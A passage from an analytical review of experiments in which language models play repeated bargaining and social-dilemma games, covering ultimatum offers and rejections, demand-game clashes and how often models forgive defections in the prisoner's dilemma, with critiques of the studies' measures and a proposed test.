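This looks very similar to Guo's result. Offers fell by about 1.5 units a round in both experiments, and rejections peaked with two or three rounds left. Guan and colleagues didn't analyze the agents' reasons, but the agents rejected almost no offers at the end, which suggests they knew when the game would finish.

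Guan and colleagues also ran a seven-round trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. The simulated agents became more generous with repetition rather than stingier, both sending and returning more over the rounds. Unlike in the ultimatum game, sending more money increases the total, so both players can gain from it.

*Learning (Not) To Yield* (Avrahami, Güth and colleagues, 2010) suggests a way to think about the decline. It argues that the outcome of repeated ultimatum play depends on who yields first. If responders start to accept low offers, proposers never need to learn to offer more, and the split becomes unequal. Responders never need to learn to accept low offers if proposers quickly learn that such offers fail. Proposers have more reason to learn, because they lose more than responders when a greedy offer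 is rejected, but they can't learn that low offers fail if responders keep accepting them. GPT-4 accepted nearly every offer in round one, which gave the proposer a reason to try a lower one.

### Do people play this way?

Guan and colleagues describe the falling offers and the mid-game peak in rejections as consistent with human behavior in repeated ultimatum games, but they cite no study for this. The mean offer in their single-round game was 41 out of 100, which is within the 40 to 50 that people typically offer.

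The repeated game is harder to compare with human play because there is little evidence on people who keep the same partner. Avrahami and colleagues knew of only one such experiment, Slembeck's, and describe its conflict rates as "outrageous". They attribute these rates to players trying to build a reputation for toughness early so that they can profit from it later. The Light Society agents did roughly the reverse, opening with fairly generous offers, and rejections became common only later. Their rejection rate peaked at 19%, not much above the average of about 16% that Guo takes from a review of ordinary human ultimatum games. Slembeck's results therefore don't support the claim that the agents' pattern is human-like.

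*Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which repeated play with the same opponent made people behave more fairly. The simulations don't match this result either, since their offers moved steadily away from an equal split.

In Avrahami and colleagues' own experiment, 128 students divided 10 points in each of 100 rounds, although they changed partners. Proposers made an offer while responders stated the smallest amount they would accept. The average offer was 4.97 points and the average demand was 4.80. Equal splits were not especially common at first. They became more frequent during the first half of the session, then declined sharply toward the end, mainly because responders lowered their demands.

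The students resembled the language models only near the end, when, like GPT-4, they became easier to satisfy with few rounds left to influence. Before that, the students had moved toward equal splits, while the models moved away from them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the students took about 50 rounds to settle into equal sharing and the models had five or ten. The same model might behave differently over a hundred rounds.

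People also make offers that they expect to fail. In *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game*, researchers asked players what they thought the other side would accept. Of 170 offers, 36 were below the minimum the proposer had estimated. Responders were poor at predicting the offers they would receive and didn't improve with experience, so a GPT-4 responder that predicts better offers while its share shrinks may not be so unusual.

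### How much depends on the model and the prompt

Both experiments with repeated rounds used particular personas, and Guo tested a single model from 2023. One-round ultimatum games show how much the willingness to reject varies, but not whether a model would keep rejecting offers until the split improves.

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models, without assigning them personas, for the smallest share of a total they would accept. The totals ranged from 10 to 10,000 dollars. The table gives each model's average across all versions of the question.

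| Model | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 36.3% |
| Mistral (7B) | 46.7% |

If these models applied the same minimums in every round of Guo's game, GPT-5 mini would accept anything a selfish proposer was likely to offer, while Mistral would usually reject an opening offer of 31 dollars. These minimums are averages, and a model's minimum could vary with the players and the amount being divided. The small Llama model required at least half when it advised a person or played against one, but accepted very little when it played for itself against another AI. The DeepSeek model's minimum fell by almost 7 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the amount.

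The average acceptance rate across models can be close to the human rate even when individual models' rates are not. In Ferraz, Olah and colleagues' *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (2025), 17 open models decided whether to accept 8 euros out of 40. On average they accepted 80.4% of the time, compared with 81.0% for people, but one model accepted 19.6% of the time and five accepted every time.

Ferraz and colleagues also gave the models personalities on a five-step scale from cooperative to ruthless. The most cooperative personality accepted 68.9% of the offers, the middle one 91.6% and the most ruthless 75.4%. Guo's fair responders also rejected more offers than the selfish ones, but the results from the ruthless end of the scale show that selfishness doesn't always make a model more accepting. A prompt that describes someone willing to harm others may lead a model to punish for a reason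 other than fairness.

Prompts that induced sadness or disgust also raised rejection rates in most of the models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), as these emotions do in people. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a GPT model was willing to accept as little as 1 dollar in all 100 runs, whereas Guo's fair GPT-4 responders often turned down 20 or more. That experiment and Guo's differ in several ways besides the number of rounds, so repetition may not be the main reason for the gap.

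A model that accepts low offers in a single-round game won't necessarily accept them when the game is repeated. A capable model that accepts 1% in a single round could reject 30% in the first of ten rounds if it predicts that the proposer will respond with a better offer. It could also use backward induction and accept any offer in both games.

No published test of a 2026 model in the repeated ultimatum game appears to settle whether models reject low offers until the split improves. Affonso measures reciprocity in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, but in cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Retaliating in those games, unlike rejecting an offer, doesn't reduce a model's payoff for that round, so a model that retaliates readily there may still accept low offers in the ultimatum game.

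## How do models adjust when both state their demands at once?

In the demand game, both agents state their demands at the same time, so neither can reject the other's offer, and they can react to a greedy demand only in the next round. Experimenters have measured how much language models demand on average, how far their combined demands are from the total available, and how much they earn. No published analysis appears to report how often a model concedes, holds firm or escalates after its partner asks for too much.

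### Five rounds of divide-a-dollar

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports a five-round demand game played by 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model played every other model and a copy of itself, making 276 pairs, and each pair played at least four games. After every round, each agent saw the other's demand and the reasoning behind it. The prompt didn't include the number of remaining rounds, so the agents couldn't plan for the last one.

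The researchers tested whether models that process text in similar ways also cooperate better. To measure this representational similarity, they fed the same texts to both models and compared the patterns of activity inside them, which gave a score between 0 and 1. A rise from 0 to 1 was associated with an increase of 13.7% to 29.9% in each agent's total earnings, depending on the texts used for the comparison. On the texts that gave the largest effect, the pairs' actual scores ran only from 0.11 to 0.92, which implies a difference in earnings of about 24% between the least and most similar pairs.

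The researchers also estimate that a full step in similarity adds about 44 cents to an agent's earnings over the five rounds, after allowing for the gap between the two demands. If that is roughly 30% of what an agent earns in a completely dissimilar pair, such an agent earns about $1.45, compared with $2.50 from five equal splits. Agents in the most similar pairs would still earn only about $1.85. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the models wasted a good deal of money, either by clashing or by asking for too little.

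The researchers found that the gap between the two demands had no significant effect on earnings, which suggests that similar models did not earn more simply because they asked for similar amounts. But this doesn't rule out much, because earnings depend on the sum of the demands and not on the gap. For example, demands of 40 and 60 cents pay out in full even though they are 20 cents apart, while two identical demands of 75 cents pay nothing.

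### How unclaimed money can cause a clash

The clash described earlier between Phi-3-medium and its partner, Gemma 3 1B (a very small model from Google), comes from one of these games. Phi-3-medium opens by demanding 40 cents. It explains that this leaves room for the other player, since both might get nothing if it asked for the whole dollar. Gemma demands 50 cents without giving a reason, so 10 cents go unclaimed.

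Those 10 cents give each agent a reason to ask for more. Phi-3-medium's increase to 45 cents would have been safe if Gemma had asked for 50 again instead of 75. Under the proportional split rule that Piche and colleagues use, demands of 45 and 75 would have given Phi-3-medium 37.5 cents and Gemma 62.5.

Neither agent had anything to punish, since neither had asked for more than half in the first round. Gemma again gives no reason, so its motive is unknown. But it had just read that its partner was leaving room, and an agent told to maximize its money could take that as a reason to ask for more.

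Gemma's increase to 75 cents was enough to cause the clash, because the total would have exceeded a dollar even if Phi-3-medium had kept its original demand of 40 cents. But two agents can also clash when each makes a sensible adjustment. If each had claimed the spare 10 cents and expected the other not to change its demand, they would have asked for 50 and 60 cents and lost the whole dollar. An equal split avoids this problem because it leaves no spare money for both to claim.

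After its demand clashes with Gemma's greedy demand for 75 cents, Phi-3-medium writes that it should reassess its strategy to avoid such outcomes, which sounds like a plan to concede. To avoid another clash, it would have to drop to 25 cents if Gemma asks for 75 again, but it could stay at 45 if Gemma returns to 50. The printed transcript stops before the third round, so it doesn't show how Phi-3-medium responds to a greedy demand. The researchers have released their data, which should make it possible to follow such games to the end.

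### Raising demands after a gain

In an older and longer experiment, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of GPT-3.5 demand shares of 100 gold coins in each of 20 rounds. If the demands added up to more than 100, nobody got anything. The agents began close to the equal share of 10 coins, then demanded more after a round that paid and retreated to a safer amount after one that paid nothing. The paper, *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, reports that across all eight games in the study, the previous round's outcome influenced GPT-3.5 more than any reasoning about the best strategy.

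An agent like this reacts to its own payoff, no matter who caused the clash. In a two-player example, such an agent first demands 50 out of 100, then adds 5 after a round that pays and subtracts 10 after a round that doesn't. This rule is invented, but it follows the pattern Huang and colleagues describe. The table shows the agent's demands against two partners, with brackets around those that earned nothing.

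| Partner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the same rule | 50 | (55) | 45 | 50 | (55) | 45 | 50 | (55) | 45 | 50 |
| Always demands 70 | (50) | (40) | 30 | (35) | 25 | 30 | (35) | 25 | 30 | (35) |

Two agents that follow the rule clash in three rounds out of ten. Each earns 335 units instead of the 500 it would get from equal splits, although neither is following a strategy to exploit or punish the other.

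Against the partner that always demands 70, the agent earns only 140 units, less than half of what it would get by accepting 30 every round. The partner earns 350 units. It would earn the same by always demanding 50, because the agent would then demand more than 50 in three rounds. The clashes greatly reduce the greedy partner's earnings but give it no incentive to demand an even split instead.

Huang and colleagues also report that the combined demands of their ten agents averaged close to 100 coins despite the fluctuations. Agents can reach that average without settling on a split. In the first row of the table, the combined demands average exactly 100, but the agents get nothing in three of the ten rounds.

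The same problem affects their comparison of 13 models, which scores each one by how far the combined demand is from 100 coins in an average round. Out of a best possible 100, GPT-4 Turbo scored 98.1, GPT-4o 95.2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 93.8. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 scored 68.6, and Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model, only 1.2. So the better models of 2024 already kept their total close to the limit. But a total of 90 scores the same as 110, even though everyone collects at 90 and nobody does at 110. The score also ignores how the agents divide the coins, so one agent could take 91 and leave 1 for each of the others without lowering the score.

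Instructions changed GPT-3.5's demands considerably. Asking it to think step by step made very large demands less common and raised its score by 15.3 points. Telling it to be a cooperative assistant also raised the score, and telling it to be selfish lowered it.

With ten players, an agent cannot easily punish only one. If it pushes the total over 100 in response to a greedy player, eight others who may have done nothing wrong also lose their coins. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how GPT-3.5 responded to gains and losses than of how it treated a greedy partner.

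### What newer models demand

Affonso had more recent models play a two-player demand game with 100 tokens. Each prompt included the full history and stated the total number of rounds, which was ten in most games. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% of the tokens on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When 16 of the 25 models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%.

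Most of these models therefore asked for less than half on average, which wastes tokens. Two agents that each demand 36 tokens leave 28 unclaimed, or 280 over ten rounds. These low demands may reflect modesty or just caution. Suppose a demand of 36 always fits and a demand of 50 fails whenever the partner asks for more than half. Demanding 50 then earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 72% of the time. An agent that expects a 30% chance of such a partner does better with 36, even if it cares only about its own tokens.

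Low demands also make it easier for a partner to be greedy. If an agent always asks for 32 tokens, a partner that detects the pattern can demand 68 every round without a clash. The agent still gets what it asked for, so it may never have a reason to change.

### Do cooperative models demand less?

Affonso calls a model's cooperativeness and its aggressiveness in negotiation "orthogonal", meaning that one doesn't predict the other. He writes that a model cooperating 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma does not demand less in bargaining.

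The structure of the games makes this plausible. An agent that always chooses its best reply for the current round will defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the demand game it will ask for 50 if it expects its partner to do the same. The same agent would therefore look ruthless in the first game and fair in the second. Retaliation also lowers an agent's own payoff for the round in the demand game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. For both reasons, a model's record in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to what it would do if a partner claimed 70 out of 100.

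But Affonso's evidence that the two traits are unrelated is weaker than his wording suggests. The 32% to 51% range comes from games played mostly by cheaper models, which cooperated between 1.5% and 57% of the time. The models that cooperated about 70% of the time were four larger Claude models, which never played against another language model, only against programs with fixed strategies, with one game per program. Affonso also gives no correlation between demands and cooperation, only the range of demands.

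The averages by company suggest a possible link between cooperating and demanding less. The Claude models were relatively cooperative and made low demands, while OpenAI's newest models, some of which hardly ever cooperated, demanded more. With so few companies, this isn't strong evidence either.

Affonso's overall cooperation rates also combine ten games, one of which closely resembles a demand game. In this "commons dilemma", each player harvests up to 50 units from a shared resource, and everyone gets nothing if the total harvest exceeds 70. The overall rate may therefore already reflect how modest a model's demands are. A fairer comparison would use only the prisoner's dilemma games and the demand game, with the same models and kinds of partners in both.

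Even a strong correlation between the averages wouldn't show whether reactions carry over from one game to the other. Two models could both demand 45 on average even if one gives in to greedy partners and the other refuses to.

### Split or steal

In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) classified reactions round by round in a related game called split or steal. They ran 160 games of 15 rounds in Portuguese. Four small open models played as 20 characters, such as a trusting psychology student and a man who retaliates if someone betrays him. Their partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, which played without a character. In each round, the two agents exchanged messages and then chose at the same time to split or steal.

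The game has the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma, with splitting as cooperation and stealing as defection, so the players don't divide a fixed sum despite the game's name. A player facing a stealer therefore does better by stealing too, unlike in the demand game, where a greedy reply doesn't help.

Both agents split in about 74% of rounds, one stole while the other split in fewer than 11%, and both stole in the remaining 15% or so. When one agent stole, the other was therefore more likely to steal than to split. Retaliation would produce this pattern, but so would each agent expecting the other to steal.

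Leon and colleagues also matched each game to a strategy. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most games. Two Gemma models varied more, and some of their games matched tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger. An agent that always splits hasn't necessarily forgiven anything, because its partner may never have stolen. The rule for grim trigger is also loose. A game qualifies if the agent splits in the first round and, after some steal by its partner, steals in every remaining round. An agent that steals in round 15, the final round, because its partner stole in round 14 can therefore qualify, even though tit-for-tat would make the same move. Because the procedure checks for grim trigger first, it probably labels some tit-for-tat games as grim trigger.

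The agents' messages mentioned vengeance more often when both agents stole than when one stole from a partner who split, which suggests that many one-sided steals were opportunistic. The messages may also have affected the choices. Agents running on Ministral often announced their decision at the end of a message, so GPT-4.1 mini could sometimes see that decision before making its own.

### Testing the response to a greedy demand

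Affonso's two measures for bargaining games, the average demand and its standard deviation within a game, don't show how an agent responds to greed. In the invented example below, three agents each face a partner who demands 70 in round 3 and 50 in all the other rounds, and they respond differently in round 4.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
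| **Partner** | 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Agent that concedes** | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| **Agent that holds firm** | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Agent that escalates** | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

All three agents make one demand of 40, one of 60 and four of 50. Their demands have the same average and standard deviation, and differ only in order.

A better test would take every round in which the partner demanded more than half and record whether the agent's own demand fell, stayed the same or rose from that round to the next. Small changes need a cutoff, because an agent that moves from 50 to 49 has hardly conceded.

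The researcher would then have to separate a reaction to greed from a reaction to earning nothing. If an agent demands 50 and its partner 70, the partner's greed causes the clash, whereas the agent causes it if the demands are reversed. An agent that retreats by the same amount in both cases is probably responding to the lost payoff, as GPT-3.5 seemed to do. A greedy demand can also fit within the total, for example when the partner asks for 60 and the agent for 35. These rounds belong in a separate group, because the agent has seen its partner's greed but still received everything it asked for.

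The researcher should also follow the next few rounds to see how long the agent holds firm and what it demands once its partner returns to 50.

This test would be easiest to run with a scripted partner that demands 50 for three rounds, 70 for the next three and 50 for the rest. The same model would also play against a partner that always demands 50. Any change that appears only in the first game is more likely to be a response to the partner's higher demands. Scripting the partner also avoids a problem with games between two models, where an agent's own low demands may encourage its partner to demand more.

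Affonso's public data should allow a first version of the test. He says the files contain every action, payoff and piece of visible reasoning, in order. His plan for the 16 cheaper models includes five games for each of the 120 pairs and five for each model against itself, for a total of 680 demand games. If each has ten rounds, they would contain up to 12,240 replies to a partner's previous demand. The whole dataset is about a tenth smaller than planned, and it isn't clear how many replies follow a greedy demand, but there could easily be enough to compare the models.

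There is much less data on the larger Claude models and the other expensive ones. Each played only one demand game against each of a few programs, and Affonso doesn't list what those programs demanded. If none demanded more than half, the files can't show how these models respond to greed.

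## Do models forgive a single defection?

Researchers have tested forgiveness more directly in the prisoner's dilemma than in division games. In the best-known test, GPT-4's partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Later studies found that some models return to cooperation quickly. But how forgiving a model appears depends heavily on the partner's record, the wording of the prompt and what the researchers count as forgiveness.

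### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Akata and colleagues had five language models play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds against each other and against three simple programs. One program always cooperated, another always defected, and the third defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. The prompt stated the number of rounds, and the models answered with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning.

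GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with the program that always cooperated. Against the program that defected once and the program that always defected, it cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine. This fits grim trigger. Tit-for-tat would have gone back to cooperating with the program that defected once, and win-stay lose-shift would have cooperated in alternate rounds with the program that always defected.

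The other models' results show why the constant cooperator is a necessary comparison. Claude 2 defected eight times against the program that defected once and nine times against the constant cooperator, so its defections don't look like a grudge. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, defected only once against the program that defected once but nine times against the constant cooperator, so its result isn't much evidence of forgiveness. Llama 2 (70B) and text-davinci-002 never defected against anyone, so their cooperation isn't much evidence of forgiveness either.

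GPT-4 was stricter with some partners than with others. In one game against Claude 2, it defected seven times and scored 43 points, a total possible only if Claude 2 exploited it twice. A true grim-trigger player can be exploited only once, because it defects in every round after its partner's first defection.

### A grudge, or just the best move?

Akata and colleagues point out, as an objection to their own result, that defecting may simply have been optimal. The program cooperates from round two on whatever GPT-4 does, so each further defection earns 10 points instead of 8. The table compares GPT-4's play with two strategies for the same game that are more forgiving.

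| GPT-4's behavior after round one | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in all nine rounds (what it did) | 90 | 10 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 74 | 74 |
| Cooperates immediately | 72 | 82 |

Compared with a single act of retaliation, the long punishment gave GPT-4 16 more points and its partner 64 fewer. Defecting in every round is also the equilibrium when both players know which round is last, so the result can't show that GPT-4 defected to punish its partner.

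Self-interest doesn't explain the whole pattern, however. GPT-4 earned 80 points by cooperating with the constant cooperator, when it could have earned 100 by defecting in every round. If it had only been maximizing its points, it would have defected against that partner too. The early defection evidently changed how GPT-4 played, though the higher payoff may have helped to keep it defecting.

GPT-4 might also have failed to notice that its partner had stopped defecting. To check this, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds and scored 95 points, so the clearer description of its partner made it more exploitative rather than more forgiving.

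The researchers also varied the order of the options, their letter labels, and whether the payoffs were points, dollars or coins. GPT-4 and its partner both cooperated in at most one round in ten in every version except two that used coins. Cover stories, explicit goals and longer games didn't make GPT-4 more forgiving. Akata and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't depend on any particular feature of the prompt, which is mostly fair, though the two coin versions remain unexplained.

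In the 2023 version of their paper, Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 did begin cooperating again, in round three, after they added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. They took the idea from research showing that people forgive more readily when they know others can make mistakes. If GPT-4 retaliated once and then cooperated to the end, it earned 74 points instead of 90, and its partner's total rose from 10 to 74.

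The added information may have led GPT-4 to treat the defection as an accident by a partner worth keeping. It may also have hinted that forgiveness was the expected answer. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but it shows that GPT-4 could forgive in a game where refusing to forgive scored higher.

### Partners that defect at random

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested how models treat partners that defect more often than once in ten rounds. Llama 2 and Llama 3, both with 70 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 each played 100-round games against a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers varied that probability from 0 to 1 and repeated each game 100 times. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the record of play. The models answered most questions with at least 80% accuracy, so confusion about the game probably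 doesn't explain the results.

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when the partner defected in less than 30% of rounds. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with partners that cooperated in 40% of rounds or fewer, but its cooperation rose steeply once the partner cooperated in more than about 60%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. For both models, the best-fitting strategy switched from grim trigger to unconditional cooperation as the partner cooperated more often.

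Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its partner always cooperated, and grim trigger fitted its play throughout. A grim-trigger player can have such a low rate even if its partner defects in only 5% of rounds, because the first defection usually comes early. Over 100 rounds, that player would cooperate in only about 20.

Fontana and colleagues measure forgiveness by how often a model cooperates again after a defection. They lower the score each time the partner returns to cooperation and the model keeps defecting. By this measure Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave rare defections, but they also seldom retaliated against them, so their forgiveness seems to be more a matter of not reacting than of punishing the partner and then cooperating again. None of the three models tested was ever forgiving, quick to retaliate and unwilling to defect first at the same time, as tit-for-tat is.

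Forgiveness also can't improve the behavior of a partner that moves at random. Defecting every round earns the most points against such a partner, so a model gave up points each time it forgave a defection. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore look more generous than they might in a game where holding a grudge would provoke the partner. The models also saw only the last ten rounds, which mattered especially for Llama 2.

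### Forgiveness in tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into tournaments with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that moves at random. Every agent played every other. The most successful types had more copies in the next phase, and the least successful had fewer. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the prompt included that probability. The models read the record of the current match and wrote a short explanation before choosing each move.

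The table shows how often three small models cooperated immediately after a partner exploited them, in tournaments with a 10% chance of ending after each round.

| Model | Mostly classic strategies | Same, with a random player added back each phase | Mostly language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | did not play | did not play | 62.6% |

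Claude was the most forgiving and Gemini the least. Claude also cooperated 39.7% of the time after both players had defected, compared with about 15% for Gemini and 16% for GPT-4o mini. Gemini was even less forgiving when matches were expected to be shorter. It cooperated 1.7% of the time after being exploited when the chance of the match ending was 25%, and never when that chance was 75%.

The same model's forgiveness rate changed a good deal between tournaments. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often among language models as among classic strategies, although the chance of a match ending was the same. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini learned to forgive random defections in the noisier tournament. It couldn't have learned this from earlier matches, because its prompt contained only the record of the current match. The difference between tournaments must come from the matches themselves,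 or from chance, since each tournament ran only once.

The most likely explanation is the partner's record. When the language models mostly played each other, they cooperated in more than 90% of their moves, so a defection usually interrupted a long run of cooperation. Among the classic strategies, a defection was more often one of several. In one match, GPT-4o mini counted two cooperative moves and eight defections by its partner before defecting. Like Llama 2 in Fontana and colleagues' games, it seems to have forgiven defections more readily when its partner had mostly cooperated.

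Claude was forgiving and still grew from four copies to five in the tournament of mostly language models. The other types of player also began with four copies each. Gemini and a program that infers its partner's strategy rose to six each, GPT-4o mini fell to three, and the random player died out.

### Asking for the reply to every outcome

Pal and colleagues asked models to respond to invented previous rounds, which let them examine each outcome separately. All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated after a one-sided defection.

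We can use these numbers to calculate how each model would treat a partner that defects once and then always cooperates. The fourth column gives the chance that the model is cooperating again two rounds after the defection, which leaves it time to retaliate once.

| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting its partner | Cooperating again two rounds later | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
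| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 100% | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 13 | 49 | 99% | Generous tit-for-tat |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 27 | 54% | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2% | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0% | Grim trigger |

Claude and GPT-4o both retaliate every time, but Claude stops after one round, while GPT-4o never stops. This difference shows only from the third column onwards.

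The models also differ after mutual defection. Claude cooperated 50 times out of 50, Llama 28 times, Gemini 21 times and GPT-4o never. Because Claude returns to cooperation, a player who always defects against its strategy, Forgiver, earns 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. This averages 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation. If each round might be the last, defecting is slightly better because the 5 comes before the 1. Pal and colleagues found that Claude's strategy is therefore a Nash equilibrium in an endless game but not in one that might stop.

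The weakness did little harm in practice. Pal and colleagues calculated how the five models' strategies would score against one another in 15 versions of the experiment, and Claude's came first in 12. A forgiving strategy does well against these models because the others mostly cooperated and the few early defections came largely from Gemini, which defected in 9 of its 50 opening moves.

The counts make the strategy labels look more stable than they are. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence giving the probability that the game would end after each round, Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger, even when that probability was only 1%. By the calculation in the table, Llama's chance of cooperating again after a single defection would fall from 99% to zero. GPT-4o became more forgiving, moving to a strategy between grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Only Claude kept its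 strategy from the first experiment at every probability tested.

Fifty repetitions don't solve this problem, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time. The repetitions mainly show how consistently the model answers one exact prompt. The researchers also couldn't confirm the strategies in live play, because when the models played each other in games of at least ten rounds, all of them cooperated throughout and there were no defections to forgive.

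### Are the newer models reciprocal or just defensive?

Affonso calculated conditional cooperation rates for 25 models and sorted them into types. These are some of his results.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
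| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 14.3% | 22.2% | None of these |

Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always returned cooperation, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, whatever its partner did.

The distinction between reciprocators and grudge-holders is much weaker. Affonso bases it on the third column, contrasting the Claude models' 4% to 9% with less than 3% for the Gemini 3 models. But he also calls GPT-4.1 a reciprocator, even though it forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash forgave more often than Claude Opus 4.6 because it cooperated now and then regardless of what had happened.

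Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score zero in that column, so a low rate there isn't a sign of a grudge. A grudge should lower the rate in the second column. Gemini 3 Flash does score lower there than Claude Opus 4.6, but it also tends to defect in the last round. In a ten-round game, that alone would reduce a perfect score to 8 out of 9, or 89%. Grudges or other causes would then account for only about 5 percentage points.

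The rates also combine results from very different partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso tested models against 13 scripted strategies, including one that always defected and one that moved at random. Suppose an agent forgives a partner that defects once in ten rounds, but sensibly never cooperates again with one that always defects. It takes its one chance to forgive the first partner and none of its nine chances to forgive the second, so its combined forgiveness rate is 1 in 10. If it also stops cooperating with the random partner, which defects about half the time, the rate falls to about 7%, not far above Claude Opus 4.6's. A rate that low could therefore come either from a model that forgives isolated defections or from one that forgives none and occasionally cooperates for some other reason.

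Claude Opus 4.6 also played only scripted partners, each once per type of game, whereas Gemini 3 Flash faced other language models as well, including some that almost always defected. Their forgiveness rates therefore come from different mixes of partners. With so few games, a difference of 4 percentage points is hard to interpret.

Affonso argues that a forgiveness rate of 4% to 9% is enough to prevent permanent mutual defection, but cooperation would return slowly. If two agents with Claude Opus 4.6's rates reacted only to each other's last move and had both just defected, each would have only a 24% chance of cooperating eight rounds later.

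Llama 3.3 cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, which is the hardest pattern to explain. Affonso leaves open whether it comes from the training data or from the later training on human feedback. It could also come from combining ten different games, including public goods games and a game about whether to visit a crowded bar. If Llama cooperated more in games where its partners often defected, and less in games where they mostly cooperated, the combined rates could show this pattern even if it ignored its partner's moves within every game. Separate rates for each game would settle this, and they should be easy to calculate from Affonso's public data.

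### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect forgiveness.

| Study | Models | Partner | Length of game | What counts as forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4 and four others from 2022–23 | Program that defects in round one only | Ten rounds, known | Cooperating at any point afterwards |
| Fontana and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 | Program that moves at random | 100 rounds | Cooperating again after a defection, with a penalty for ignoring a reformed partner |
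| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Small OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models | Classic strategies and other models | 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending each round | Cooperating right after being exploited |
| Pal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 | Invented previous round | "Several rounds" | Cooperation counted separately after each outcome |
| Affonso | 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | Scripted strategies, plus other models for the cheaper ones | Mostly ten rounds, known | Cooperating after any defection by the partner |

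Some of the disagreement comes from the measures alone, because the same strategy can count as forgiving on one test and unforgiving on another. Tit-for-tat would count as forgiving in Akata and colleagues' test, since it resumes cooperating once its partner does, but it scores zero on Payne and Alloui-Cros's measure and on Affonso's. Win-stay lose-shift would never return to cooperation in Akata and colleagues' test. Against a constant defector, however, it cooperates every other round, so it would score 44% on Affonso's measure in a ten-round game.

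The measures don't explain all the differences between studies, because Llama 3.3 (70B) behaved quite differently in two of them. In Pal and colleagues' experiment it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but in Affonso's it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated. Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter, always used L for cooperation, and didn't say when the game would end. Affonso changed the letters at random, allowed written reasoning, gave the number of rounds and used settings that made the answers more variable. Any of these differences could matter, as could the mixture of games in Affonso's data. A single sentence can be enough to change Llama's behaviour, since the one about stopping turned it into a grim-trigger player.

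The differences between companies are somewhat more consistent. Claude models were the most forgiving in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament and among the most forgiving in Pal and colleagues' experiment, and Gemini models forgave little in either. OpenAI's models varied. GPT-4 and GPT-4o resembled grim trigger, GPT-4o mini forgave almost half the time when playing other language models, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in the first place.

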